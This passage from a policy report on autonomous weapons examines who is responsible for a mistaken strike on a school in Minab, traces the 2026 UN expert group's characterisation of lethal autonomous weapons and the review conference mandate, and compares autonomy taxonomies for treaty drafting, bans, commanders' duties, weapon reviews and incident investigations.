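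### Does control spread this widely belong to nobody?

Gizmodo's opinion piece about the war, *Using Grok to Bomb Iran and the Twisted Dream of Causing Death*, warns of a world in which no human is ever to blame for the deaths. The worry is that the analyst trusts the database, the lawyer trusts the analyst, the commander trusts them both, and the crew trusts the commander, so each person has some control but not enough to be responsible.

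A long series of checks can be much weaker than it looks. Suppose 20 of 1,000 target records are wrong, and five people review each record, each catching half of the errors. If they use separate sources and their mistakes are unrelated, only one error in 32 gets past all five, so fewer than one wrong target remains on average. If all five use the same record and tend to miss the same errors, as many as ten could get through. And if the errors come from changes at the sites that the records don't show, all 20 get through, even with 50 reviewers. Adding an officer who looks at the same screen therefore adds hardly any control.

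Speed makes this worse. torre.news' *Probe finds US fault in deadly Iran school strike*, paraphrasing The New York Times, says layers of review can break down early in a war, when staff process many targets under pressure. A reviewer short of time has good reason to assume the previous one was careful.

But people who share control still have it. In the Minab case, somebody was responsible for keeping the record up to date, somebody decided how many people would check targets, and somebody approved this target. If CNN's sources are right, staff also had warnings in time to act on them. The unpublished findings may well identify these people. If they do, blame seems to belong to nobody mainly because the Pentagon hasn't released the findings, and less because so many people were involved.

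The kind of responsibility at stake also matters. Small omissions by different people may not add up to a crime by any of them, but military discipline can also deal with carelessness. A state is responsible for violations by its armed forces regardless of which officer or program made the mistake. In *Iran*, Human Rights Watch (2026) argued that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. It called on the United States to publish the findings, discipline or prosecute those responsible, and fix whatever had failed.

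The more serious problem is that the powers needed for control may be split among different people. The analysts who know that a record is old may have no authority to stop a strike, while the commander who has that authority doesn't know it is old. The strike then goes ahead unless the commander finds out in time. A warning on a screen is a weak way to tell the commander because, as with a veto, the process can continue without anyone responding.

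A stricter rule would make the warning work like an approval. Every target record would have an expiry date and a named officer responsible for it, and the software would not pass on an expired target until that officer had confirmed it from a recent source. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition likewise requires someone who is both informed and responsible.

Following such a rule needn't take long. If 200 of the 1,000 records had expired and each took four hours to check against a new image, the checks would take 800 hours, or one 40-hour week for 20 analysts. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, but the United States and Israel chose the date on which this war began, so their planners could have fitted in the extra week. During the war the delay would matter more, because some lawful targets would move or disappear while analysts checked them. Commanders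 would want a way to override the rule in emergencies, and they should have to give their name and reasons each time, because otherwise overriding it would soon become routine.

A named officer could still become a scapegoat if the leadership never provided the staff to carry out the check. To prevent this, the record should also show how many targets the officer had to confirm and in how much time. An officer who had to confirm 15 targets in a week can fairly be held responsible for a mistake. If there were 500, most of the responsibility lies with whoever set the workload.

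Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, thinks that whether a person or a machine decides on a strike matters less than whether anyone checks the decision afterwards. He told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI can speed up this kind of error if it merely copies what the military already does. Checking after a strike is too late for the people in the first building, but it can protect people in buildings targeted later. If one record was out of date because analysts had neglected Iran's naval bases, others on the same list probably were too, and a quick assessment on the first day would have given planners a reason to recheck them before the remaining 12,000 strikes of that month.

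## What have states written into their definitions and the UN text?

The strike on the school in Minab would fall outside most definitions of an autonomous weapon, because people appear to have approved the target. A treaty's definition would determine which attacks it covers, and governments have argued for more than a decade about where to set the threshold. On 4 September 2026 the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) agreed on a working characterisation, which is not binding but will probably be the starting point for any treaty.

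### Intelligence or independence?

Some governments have set the threshold for autonomy by how sophisticated the machine is. Under British military doctrine of 2017, a system was autonomous only if it could understand higher-level intent and choose among courses of action without depending on human oversight. No weapon then in service could do this, so the government could say it had no fully autonomous weapons. A House of Lords committee complained in 2018 that the definition was out of step with those of most other governments.

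China's working paper for the CCW talks in 2022 divided autonomous weapons into unacceptable and acceptable ones. An unacceptable weapon has five characteristics:

- It is lethal.
- No person intervenes at any point in its task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills regardless of the conditions and the target.
- It learns from its surroundings and develops abilities that people didn't expect.

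An acceptable weapon may be highly autonomous, but people must be able to suspend it at any time and it must comply with IHL. The original Harpy doesn't qualify because nobody can suspend it after launch, but it isn't in the unacceptable class either, since it attacks only radars and doesn't learn.

The ICRC defines an autonomous weapon by what it does on its own, however simple the mechanism. Its older definition covers any weapon with autonomy in its critical functions, and the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE) quotes it in a draft resolution. ICRC (2026) now describes autonomous weapons as those that can select and engage targets "without further human intervention" once someone has activated them. The weapon strikes when something in its surroundings matches a generalised target profile, so the user can't determine in advance who or what it will hit.

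| Does the definition cover it? | UK, 2017 | China's unacceptable class, 2022 | ICRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot in automatic mode | No, it follows preset criteria | No, its crew can intervene | Yes |
| Original Harpy | No, it follows preset criteria | No, it attacks only radars and doesn't learn | Yes |
| Attack drone homing on a marked lorry | No | No | No, the pilot selected the target |
| Target-recommendation system | No | No | No, people approve the targets and carry out the strikes |

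A high threshold is convenient for diplomats because states will agree to ban weapons that nobody has or wants. But it excludes Patriot's automatic mode, the mode a battery was in when it killed the pilot of an F/A-18, and a munition that chooses its own target hours after launch. The ICRC's threshold is more useful for anyone interested in control because it doesn't depend on judging how intelligent a machine is.

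Drafters can easily make sophistication a criterion again by accident. Right after quoting the ICRC's definition, PACE's draft resolution concludes that autonomous weapons don't include automatic systems that follow a programmed process. This conclusion doesn't follow from the definition, and it could exclude Harpy.

Neither the UK nor China seems to have insisted on its old threshold in 2026. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the debate on 1 September, records delegations discussing British proposals for a characterisation based entirely on functions. China worried about setting the threshold too low. It pointed out that weapons triggered by their targets have existed since the First World War, and that one proposed change would cover many weapons it doesn't consider autonomous. But it didn't ask for a test of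 whether the machine can learn, and it later welcomed the adopted report.

### Which machines belong to the weapon?

The GGE worked from a "rolling text", a draft that its Chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, first circulated in 2024. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists new versions in March, May and September 2025. The first section, which characterised the weapons, was among the hardest to settle. Varella (2025) writes in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* that delegations at the September session discussed a revised version on the Thursday and further wording from the ICRC on the Friday.

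The table compares three later versions. The first comes from the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December. The second comes from the Chair's June 2026 draft, which Sari (2026) quotes in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems*. The third is the opening of paragraph 25 of the adopted report.

| | December 2025 | June 2026 | Adopted, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the parts are connected | "functionally integrated combination" | "functionally integrated technological components" | "operating together" |
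| What the system does | Can identify, select and engage a target | Can identify, select and engage a target | Is "capable of" doing so |
| Effect on people | Not in the opening sentence | Not in the opening sentence | "in a way that results in loss of life" |
| Whose intervention is absent | "a human operator in the execution of these tasks" | "a human operating the system" | "a human being operating the system" |

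The international lawyer Aurel Sari argues in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that "operating together" is wider than it looks. The November 2024 draft required an "integrated combination" and later drafts functional integration, which suggested that a component counted only if the weapon needed it to work. A military weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not have counted, because the battery can fire without the data. Components can operate together much more loosely than that. In a network of sensors, computers and launchers, one drone may spot a target today and another tomorrow, so nobody can list in advance which machines make up the weapon.

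In den Bosch told delegates that the new phrase meant the same as the old one and only avoided terms they understood differently. Israel and South Africa both welcomed the new phrase but still understood it differently. Israel, which welcomed it on 1 September, hoped for a narrower scope because "functionally integrated" had seemed ambiguous and potentially too broad. South Africa valued the new phrase for its breadth, because it took in functions that a weapon performs as part of a larger set of systems.

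If Sari is right, some states might have to legally review equipment that isn't a weapon. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to review new weapons, and a surveillance satellite could become part of a weapon merely because it can send the weapon data. This would be a burden, but reviewers ought to examine the data a weapon relies on, since the Patriot losses and the strike on Minab both began with wrong information. Even so, the phrase would have brought the Minab target record under review only if the network it belonged to could also attack without a person.

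### Capable of what, exactly?

The words "capable of" make the UN text depend on what a system can do, whereas the Pentagon's directive depends partly on what a weapon's developers and users intend. A few hours before the GGE adopted its report, In den Bosch said, according to a United Nations transcript, that paragraph 25 doesn't depend on a system's purpose or primary function, and that the group had considered proposals to include such a test but hadn't adopted them.

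Israel had wanted components that operate together "to identify, select and engage" a target, which would have tied the definition more closely to the machine's purpose. The UK, Germany, Norway, Canada, Belgium and Japan were among those that preferred "can". That wording makes the definition harder to evade, because an army can't exclude a drone by promising never to switch on its autonomous mode. But it's unclear how much modification a machine can need and still count as having the capability. Many drones with a camera and a processor could find targets by themselves after a software download, and it would be odd to call them all autonomous weapons before then. States could sensibly count whatever is installed, even if someone has disabled it.

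The system must be able to perform all three functions, since the text joins identifying, selecting and engaging with "and". Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) treats the ability to select a target without a person as the core of the definition. This fits the homing drone example, where the two wrong shots at a lorry looked identical from the ground and differed only in who had selected the target. "Identifying" is harder to interpret. The ICRC's current definition omits the word and counts landmines as autonomous weapons. If identifying means recognising what kind of object something is, a pressure mine doesn't do it, and the crudest weapons fall outside the UN definition. If it only means detecting that something is there, mines could be included, which is the kind of result China objected to.

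States disagreed more openly about whether the characterisation should refer to lethality. On Monday 31 August the Chair proposed adding that the system engages a target "with lethal force", which several delegations wanted. Israel, Japan and Greece supported the addition. Belgium feared that it would exclude cyber weapons and less-than-lethal weapons, and said that having "lethal" anywhere in the characterisation was already a major concession. Denmark noted that IHL does not use lethality as a criterion for weapons. Switzerland proposed saying only "force", which Canada, Norway and Belgium said they could accept.

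The adopted phrase, "in a way that results in loss of life", sounds narrower than any of these, but it covers weapons that are capable of killing, whether or not a particular attack kills someone. This is because, as In den Bosch recorded, "is capable of" governs everything after it, including the manner of engagement. The December draft already had a separate clause under which a weapon stays within the characterisation even if a particular use only damages objects or injures people, and the adopted paragraph kept a clause on effects. Harpy therefore counts even though it aims at radars, because its warhead can kill the crew. A device that can only jam a radio probably doesn't count.

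The last phrase concerns the absence of human intervention. The December version specified that this absence had to be "in the execution of these tasks", meaning identifying, selecting and engaging, but the adopted version leaves readers to infer it. Counting the launch of a Harpy as an intervention would defeat the purpose, since somebody launches every weapon. The phrase also does not distinguish between a person on the loop and a person out of it. A Patriot battery in automatic mode can fire without intervention while its crew watches, so paragraph 25 includes supervised weapons that China's 2022 test excluded by requiring that nobody be able to stop the weapon.

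### When a person has chosen the target

People always give an autonomous weapon some instruction about what to attack. Under the December draft, a system still counts as an autonomous weapon even if a human operator "sets the parameters of the target(s)". Later text keeps the substance of that clause but adds an exception that matters more than the clause itself.

By the last day, sub-paragraph (a) of paragraph 25 had two sentences. The first keeps a weapon within the characterisation if people have set only potential targets or their characteristics. The second excludes a weapon if the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have determined the specific target or a "specific group of targets". In den Bosch explained that these people must have determined the group themselves, such as a particular formation. If they specify a category and the system determines which objects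 in it to attack, the system remains within the characterisation.

This resembles the American rule on groups of targets, and it leaves similar doubts. Norway said on 1 September that it understood the exception to cover a vehicle with a given licence plate, or a particular convoy of tanks moving down a particular road. In Norway's view, three known enemy fighters in different parts of the battlefield would not be a specific group, because nothing connects them in space and time. The Chair's later explanation doesn't clearly require that connection. Suppose an army loads 40 faces into a swarm of small drones and sends it into a city. The swarm is exempt if a list of individuals counts as a group that people have determined. Norway's reading would not exempt it, and is much safer for a weapon that targets people by their faces.

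Delegations also argued over time. A draft on the table that Monday exempted a weapon only if people had determined both the target and the "moment of engagement". The proposals that followed show what each government was afraid of:

| Proposal | Supporters | Their reason |
|---|---|---|
| Determine the circumstances of the engagement | UK, Norway, Canada, Denmark, South Africa | Naming a target shouldn't be enough to exempt a weapon, but the exact moment is hard to fix |
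| Determine the timing of the attack | US, Japan | It deals with time concisely |
| Take the anticipated circumstances into account | Singapore, South Korea | Nobody can determine the weather or what the enemy will do |
| Delete any reference to the moment | Israel | The question is who chose the target |
| Make the moment optional, or delete it | China | Operators of weapons that a target sets off can't know the moment |

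Belgium had the opposite worry from China, fearing that the definition would exclude a weapon once someone had fixed its target and timing in advance. In den Bosch's explanation on the last day covered who determines the targets but did not mention timing. That favours Israel's position. The weakness of that position is that circumstances can change after someone chooses a target, as in the example of the ammunition depot that refugees moved into. Singapore's wording would at least have required the commander to consider such changes.

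Among the test cases, paragraph 25 clearly covers the original Harpy, since its crew chooses an area and a type of radar and the weapon selects the individual radar to attack. Patriot is capable of firing by itself in either mode, but in approval mode the operator arguably determines each target, so whether the characterisation covers the battery seems to depend on which mode its crew selects. The attack drone falls outside the characterisation as long as it can only pursue the lorry the pilot marked. Target-recommendation software also falls outside while officers decide on each target and other people carry out the strike, though on Sari's reading it could become a component of any weapon in the network that can attack alone.

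The capability test applies to the machine itself, but whether the exception applies depends on the particular attack. A lawyer reviewing a weapon before anyone has used it can't know which attacks people will plan with it, so reviewers would do best to treat every system that meets the capability test as covered.

### Control over the weapon or over its effects?

The December draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and listed measures to ensure it. Israel disliked the phrase because readers might take judgement and control as a single thing that has to continue throughout the operation. The Chair reversed the order to "control and human judgment", and that order stayed. In a second United Nations transcript, the UK supports the change because human mechanisms are only one part of the controls an armed force needs, while Greece and Canada prefer the original. Portugal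 had insisted that control must be inherently human, but the new wording no longer guarantees this, because "human" now comes after "control" and grammatically describes only "judgment".

Ireland proposed that people keep the capacity to act on their judgment for as long as the system operates. Singapore replied that this would mean constant human control and so contradict the idea of autonomy, and gave the example of air defence against threats that arrive within seconds. The objection is sound for Phalanx but much weaker for a munition that circles for four hours. Ireland's rule could have exempted weapons whose whole engagement lasts less than, say, a minute.

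The ICRC took a middle position. It agreed with Switzerland, Ireland and France that IHL doesn't necessarily require direct control over the weapon. In its view, people must instead be able to control the weapon's effects in a particular attack, by anticipating, directing and limiting them. This is close to the control a commander has over Harpy through its area, duration and target profile.

It then matters whether the measures are compulsory. Canada did not regard them as existing or cumulative obligations, and wanted states to choose among them according to the circumstances. The ICRC insisted that every measure applies to every autonomous weapon, even if the details vary, and pointed out that the measures set no maximum area or time. Bangladesh complained that words such as "can limit" turned safeguards into options. The measures are already so loose that an army could meet the one on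 duration with a limit of a week, so Canada's reading would leave very little of them.

### What disappeared, and who wanted it gone

The measures shrank in several steps, and the US and Russia were not responsible for all of them at the last minute.

| Provision | Where it stood before | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict use to military objects | December draft | Missing from the July draft |
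| Limit the number of engagements | December draft | Missing by the start of the last session |
| Don't manufacture, stockpile or transfer weapons that can't comply with IHL | December draft, later paragraph 34 | Chair removed it on 3 September |
| Due regard for ethical considerations | December draft | Removed by the time of adoption |
| Take the rules into account in design and development | December draft | References removed by the time of adoption |
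| Predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability | Added by the July draft | Removed by the time of adoption |

The first two would have been practical limits. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asked states to restrict targets to military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. A civilian bus can become a lawful target while it carries soldiers and stop being one when they get off, and a weapon that selects targets by profile would not detect either change. A tank's status doesn't depend on who is aboard. Portugal, Ireland and Egypt joined the ICRC in asking for a limit on the number of engagements. Limits on area and time don't replace this limit, because a carrier drone with 12 munitions could use all of them within half an hour and, if its target profile is wrong, could make the same mistake 12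 times.

The ICRC also proposed banning autonomous weapons that people trigger by their presence or whose target profile represents people. None of the drafts contained this ban. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons wouldn't seriously risk hitting civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It adds that police forces and armed groups might acquire them. An inspector could check compliance with the ban, at least where the target profile is stored in the weapon.

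According to a United Nations transcript, In den Bosch said on 3 September that he had dropped the paragraph on manufacture and transfer because some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening existing obligations. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the deletion, and Armenia regretted that transfers were not mentioned. Switzerland could accept the rest as a possible compromise but warned that further deletions would jeopardise the whole package. Russia called the draft another step in the right direction. The US said the main work left was the technical task of stating legal principles accurately and clearly marking anything that was not a legal principle.

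On the final day, Le Poidevin (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, that opposition from the US and Russia had put agreement in doubt. Tan (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, summarises for the Chinese state agency Xinhua a later Washington Post report based on documents and three people's accounts. According to that report, the UN cameras were off and civil society observers had left the room. The US and Russia each brought about ten lawyers, and the changes came too fast for smaller delegations to follow. The changes removed the requirements that systems work predictably and reliably, the reference to ethics, and a requirement that people review military targets identified by an AI system before a strike. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) also reports that the human review requirement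 was removed.

Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) also names Russia and the US among the states that weakened the text, and says they narrowed its scope from all international law to IHL. In den Bosch's summary refers to international law "applicable in armed conflict", which is somewhat wider than IHL. The difference could matter for human rights law, which the ICRC and Bangladesh both wanted taken into account.

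Tan notes that the Pentagon's 2023 directive contains several provisions like the ones that disappeared. The most likely explanation is that the US wanted them as policy but not as law. The Pentagon can amend or waive its directive, but other states could cite a UN text as evidence of what the law requires. Türkiye openly made a similar point before the adoption, declaring that the references to control and human judgment create no standard beyond existing IHL and that nobody should read them as requiring constant direct control.

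The remaining text is still substantial, and Human Rights Watch considers it a sufficient basis for negotiations. The report affirms that complying with the law requires human control and judgment, and restricts systems that can't comply. It also kept, in some form, measures on testing the limits of a weapon's behaviour, since In den Bosch's summary includes a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects. But this is a vaguer standard to test against than predictability and reliability, for which an evaluator can at least measure how often a weapon repeats the same behaviour.

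### Functions, limits and life cycle, but no levels

The text contains several ideas from older taxonomies. The characterisation names functions, as do the ICRC's definition and the stages that psychologists use. The December measures limited target types, duration and area, which together form a set of operating limits much like a car's. Other measures cover the weapon's life cycle, from legal review and testing before deployment to training, new review after a modification, and the investigation of incidents. Under the December draft, states were also to mitigate automation bias. The draft placed the weapon under a responsible chain of command, so it covered the organisation as well as the machine.

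No version of the text sorts weapons into levels. A weapon either falls within the characterisation or doesn't, and if it does, the circumstances determine how much control it needs. The GGE thus avoided the arguments that prevented nuclear specialists from ranking a control room. This approach also suited governments that wanted freedom to decide. Canada said the required "level of control" depends on context, but nobody attached a number to it.

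Without levels or thresholds, however, two armies can follow the same measures and still use a weapon very differently. One might send Harpy over 25 square kilometres for half an hour and the other over 400 square kilometres for four hours, and both would have limited its area and duration. An agreed maximum for area or duration would fix this, but a scale of automation wouldn't.

### Two more years in Geneva

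The GGE recommended that the CCW's Seventh Review Conference endorse its work and decide how to continue. Support for a treaty was growing. In September 2025, 39 parties and three observer states backed Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025). A year later, according to Human Rights Watch, 76 states supported moving to negotiations, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties, a majority. But the CCW decides by consensus, so in practice any party can block a decision.

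States had already made their positions clear at a preparatory meeting in September, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria argued that another mandate only to deliberate would settle nothing, and asked for a mandate to negotiate a protocol. Russia saw no convincing reason for new restrictions, because it considered existing law sufficient and expected autonomous weapons to reduce some of war's harm. It agreed that human control is important but wanted each state to choose the forms and methods, so a state could call almost any arrangement human control. China asked for a mandate that everyone could accept.

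Russia blocked the agenda when the conference opened on Monday 16 November. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the mandate then changed. A clear majority initially backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, all its operative parts were in brackets. On Friday the protocol became a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain, and later an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two on Saturday morning, the text still called on states to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both phrases, and its head of delegation reportedly said he had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. By half past three, the text called on states to "elaborate" an instrument and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

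The GGE will do this in 2027 and 2028. States will decide whether the result is a binding protocol or a non-binding framework only when the drafting is finished, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The US had favoured voluntary norms. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the group that wanted a protocol, and the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one. The figure of 76 was based on a stricter test, so the difference between the two doesn't measure how much support grew in the autumn.

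Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, defended the outcome as a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate, and repeated its call for binding rules. Løvold thinks states serious about such rules will now have to pursue them outside the CCW. They could write a stronger treaty there because Russia and the United States could not veto it, though those two countries probably would not join.

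The ICRC's assessment seems more accurate than Thöni's. To "elaborate" is a step beyond discussing elements, but the experts had already spent three years on a text for an instrument whose nature they weren't allowed to prejudge. They will now spend two more on much the same terms. The wording of paragraph 25 could also change again, since the characterisation is expressly without prejudice to future understandings, and the December draft even allowed for excluding certain types of system. Because the mandate no longer mentions prohibitions, the ICRC will have to persuade every party, including Russia, before the text can include a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

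## Which taxonomy serves which policy task?

The experts who draft the CCW instrument in 2027 and 2028 will have to decide which weapons it covers, whether to ban any of them and what commanders must do. Defence ministries must review weapons before buying them, and investigators must explain strikes that go wrong. A taxonomy that helps with one of these tasks can mislead people doing another, because taxonomies often classify the same weapon differently.

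### Six schemes, four cases

The table assumes that the attack drone can pursue only the object its pilot marked. The last row shows the main disagreement about each case.

| Scheme | Patriot | Original Harpy | Attack drone with homing software | Target-recommendation system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels, applied to the choice of target | 5 in approval mode, 6 in automatic mode | 10 | 1 | 4 |
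| Four stages (acquire, analyse, decide, act) | 7-7-5-7 or 7-7-6-7 | 10-10-10-10 | 1-1-1-10 | 8-8-4-1 |
| Operating limits | Fixed site, but sometimes in crowded airspace | Tight or loose, as the commander chooses | Tight, a single marked object | None on place or time |
| Human in, on or out of the loop | In or on | Out | In for selecting the target, out once the radio link fails | In |
| Sharkey's levels | 3 or 4 | 5 | 1, if the pilot deliberates | 2 for a list, 3 for a single proposal |
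| UN characterisation, September 2026 | Covered in automatic mode, arguably not in approval mode | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Where they disagree | How much a change of mode matters | Whether decisions before launch count as control | Whether steering alone counts as autonomy | Whether supplying the information matters |

When a Patriot crew switches to automatic mode, the battery moves to a different class under the loop scheme and probably under the UN text, because both depend on whether it can fire without a person's approval. In the four-stage model, only one of the four levels changes, by one step, since the radar and computer do the same work as before. The operating limits don't change. Patriot shot down a friendly aircraft in each mode, so the mode alone doesn't show whether a battery is safe.

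Most of the schemes put Harpy at the extreme because they classify a weapon by what people can do after launch. People set operating limits before launch, and tightening them would change none of the other five entries in Harpy's column.

The drone scores 10 for acting and 1 for deciding, so its classification depends on which function a scheme covers. The recommendation system falls outside the UN text because it applies no force, but it scores 8 on two stages of the four-stage model, which shows that officers depend on it for most of what they know. A ministry that used only the UN text could conclude that this software needs no scrutiny.

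### The case for a simple scale

Andrew Williams's *Defining Autonomy in Systems* (2015), an earlier comparison written for a NATO volume, draws on a study by 19 nations, NATO and the EU and sorts the scales into three families. Linear scales have a single list of levels, multi-dimensional scales have a separate list for each kind of function, and contextual scales also take account of the mission and surroundings.

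Williams says linear scales give policymakers a reasonable grasp of autonomy and are easy to write into guidance. The case for them is strongest in training. A Patriot crew that hears "automatic" knows at once that doing nothing will now allow a launch. Nobody could use four numbers and a description of the airspace that quickly. A simple scale also helps diplomats. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2017), a primer by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, notes that many governments stay out of technical discussions because they don't feel fluent enough, but any government can discuss the role of a person.

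The numbers are much less useful than the words. Williams reproduces scales from the US Navy's research office, a NATO industry group and Clough, a US Air Force researcher. Together with three scales from elsewhere, they give "level 4" six meanings:

| Scale | Level 4 |
|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | The computer suggests one option |
| US Navy research office | The machine does a wide range of tasks under a person's general direction |
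| Clough, for drones | The aircraft adapts to faults and events |
| NATO industry group | The machine learns and can change its own rules of behaviour |
| J3016, for cars | The system drives within limits and needs nobody to take over |
| Sharkey | A program selects a target and a person has limited time to veto it |

An order to stay at level 4 or below could therefore permit either a computer that only makes suggestions or a weapon that rewrites its own rules. Williams also criticises linear scales for being ambiguous, not being based on measurement, and not addressing particular functions. Crews and diplomats can avoid most of these problems by using words instead of numbers and naming the function, as in "automatic for launch". This keeps the advantages of a simple scale, but it describes a weapon's setting without showing whether that setting is safe.

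Williams would go further and replace the term "autonomous system" with "autonomous functioning in a system". On this view, autonomy depends on the task and the surroundings, so it is not a property like mass or temperature. Williams also considers the difference between automatic and autonomous almost irrelevant to how much human control a system needs.

### Defining what a treaty covers

For this task, drafters need a test that lawyers can apply to a machine before anyone knows how a particular commander will use it. UNIDIR compares three kinds of definition. Definitions based on technology go out of date. Definitions based on the human role are easy to discuss but hard to test. Definitions based on tasks, such as selecting and attacking a target, work for both old and new machines, though they may cover weapons that states already own.

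The UN characterisation is mainly of the third kind, and it suits the task best. The ICRC (2026) called the version in the July draft "workable and principled" and wanted states to preserve it. The characterisation also addresses two gaps that UNIDIR had pointed out. First, a definition limited to machines designed as weapons might exclude an autonomous supply convoy with a gun for self-defence. The UN text includes the convoy if its gun can find and kill targets without a person, whatever the convoy was designed for. The second gap is a network whose parts can't select and attack targets separately but can do so together. The phrase "operating together" covers such a network, but leaves it unclear which machines belong to it.

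A threshold on the ten-level scale would work badly. If a treaty covered systems that choose targets at level 7 or above, it would miss Patriot in automatic mode, which is at level 6. If reaching level 7 in any function were enough, the treaty would cover the homing drone, because its software steers, and Patriot in approval mode, because its radar tracks aircraft.

States might accept a broad definition more readily if it didn't determine what they must give up. UNIDIR recommends first defining the whole category, then identifying the problematic uses, and then choosing a response to them. States that use Patriot could then agree that its automatic mode is autonomous without agreeing to stop using it.

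### Drawing a prohibition

A ban needs a line that separates unacceptable weapons from the rest, and a reason that applies to every weapon it prohibits. The category "out of the loop" doesn't meet these requirements. It would ban Harpy over an empty sea, where a commander may be nearly sure that every matching radar is the enemy's, but allow a sentry gun that fires at people unless a supervisor objects within three seconds.

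Distinguishing offensive from defensive weapons works no better. UNIDIR points out that the two can be physically identical and differ only in the conditions under which they may fire. A laser that shoots down incoming drones could just as easily attack other targets.

Operating limits are a better criterion because they include the type of target. ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) renews the call for a specific ban on autonomous weapons that target people. No sensor can reliably tell that a person has surrendered or is a civilian, which is a reason to ban the whole class. None of the other five schemes sorts weapons by what they attack, so a ban based on them alone would not distinguish munitions that attack radars from those that attack people.

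A ban of this kind wouldn't protect the crew of a radar that Harpy attacks, or a pilot whose aircraft a computer mistakes for a missile. So states would still need limits on where and when they use weapons aimed at objects.

They would also need rules for defences that have to react faster than people can. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann 2013), a working paper for ICRAC, proposes that such a weapon wait for a human decision as long as it safely can before firing on its own. If a missile will hit in 20 seconds and the weapon needs the last six to intercept it, the crew would have 14 seconds to decide. This improves on a fixed choice between requiring approval and firing automatically. It might have helped the F/A-18's pilot, because the Patriot battery fired as soon as its launchers were ready, and even a short delay would have given the crew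 a chance to notice the mistake.

### Setting duties for commanders

A commander needs to know what to check and how long the results stay valid. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) divides the legal duty to verify a target into four parts: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether the target is lawful, and establishing which individual person or object it is. Before launching Harpy, a commander can do much of this for a type of radar, but nobody knows which individual radar Harpy will attack until it selects one.

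Sari concludes that the commander can't always complete the duty at launch, but reads the ICRC as expecting the commander to do so. The dispute also affects proportionality, because a commander who doesn't know which radar Harpy will attack can't properly weigh the harm to people living near that radar.

Tight operating limits can largely resolve this problem, because a commander who has checked every radar in a small area, and its surroundings, has already verified any target Harpy selects there. A rule could therefore require limits this tight and make the approval expire when the information goes out of date.

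Without a standard like this, "limits" could mean very little. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye declared in September that one paragraph of the GGE's report doesn't rule out autonomous functions within mission parameters that a person has authorised beforehand. A week-long search of a whole province would fit that description if a person had authorised it beforehand.

For an officer using target-recommendation software, the useful limits are on how old the information can be and how many proposals the officer has to check in an hour. Sharkey's conditions about time and knowledge of the target area help more here than the levels do. The loop scheme is the most misleading for this task because it counts the officer as in the loop whether the officer has ten seconds or ten hours for each target.

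### Reviewing a weapon before purchase

A reviewer has to find out how well each function works in every mode the weapon has, under realistic conditions and with the people who will operate it. The four-stage model is a good checklist for this. For Patriot, a reviewer would separately test whether the radar finds aircraft, whether the computer classifies them correctly and whether the crew catches the computer's errors.

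Williams likewise considers multi-dimensional scales useful for engineering and for weighing costs against benefits. A scale that Proud and colleagues developed for NASA rates observing, orienting, deciding and acting on eight levels each, which allows 4,096 combinations. A regulation could not set a rule for every combination, but a reviewer can test each of the four functions.

Williams warns that a level can depend on how the analyst divides up the functions. If a reviewer treats the homing drone's "steer to the target" as a single function, the drone gets a 10 for acting, and the pilot alone seems to choose the target. If the reviewer separates steering from finding the target again after smoke has hidden it, the second function involves selection. That function then needs its own test, because the drone's official category is the same whether its matching is strict or loose.

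The reviewer also needs to know the weapon's operating limits, because results from an empty test range are weak evidence of how it will perform in a crowded sky. The UN characterisation is a poor guide to what to review, because it leaves out recommendation software. States disagree about their duty to review weapons. Türkiye, which isn't a party to Additional Protocol I, said it would conduct legal reviews only in line with its own obligations.

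### Investigating an incident

After a mistaken strike, investigators have to establish where the error began and who could have stopped it. The four stages help with the first question. In both Patriot losses, for example, the computer went wrong at the analysis stage.

But the model doesn't cover the battery's missing communications equipment or its crew's training in the Tornado case. Investigators also need a map of the organisation, such as NATO's six targeting phases, to trace the error to people who were far from the weapon.

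The loop scheme does harm here because it identifies the person closest to the weapon, who often has the least information. An inquiry that stopped at "a human approved it" would blame the crew of the battery that shot down the Tornado and leave the software's broad criteria in place for the next crew.

### What could an inspector see?

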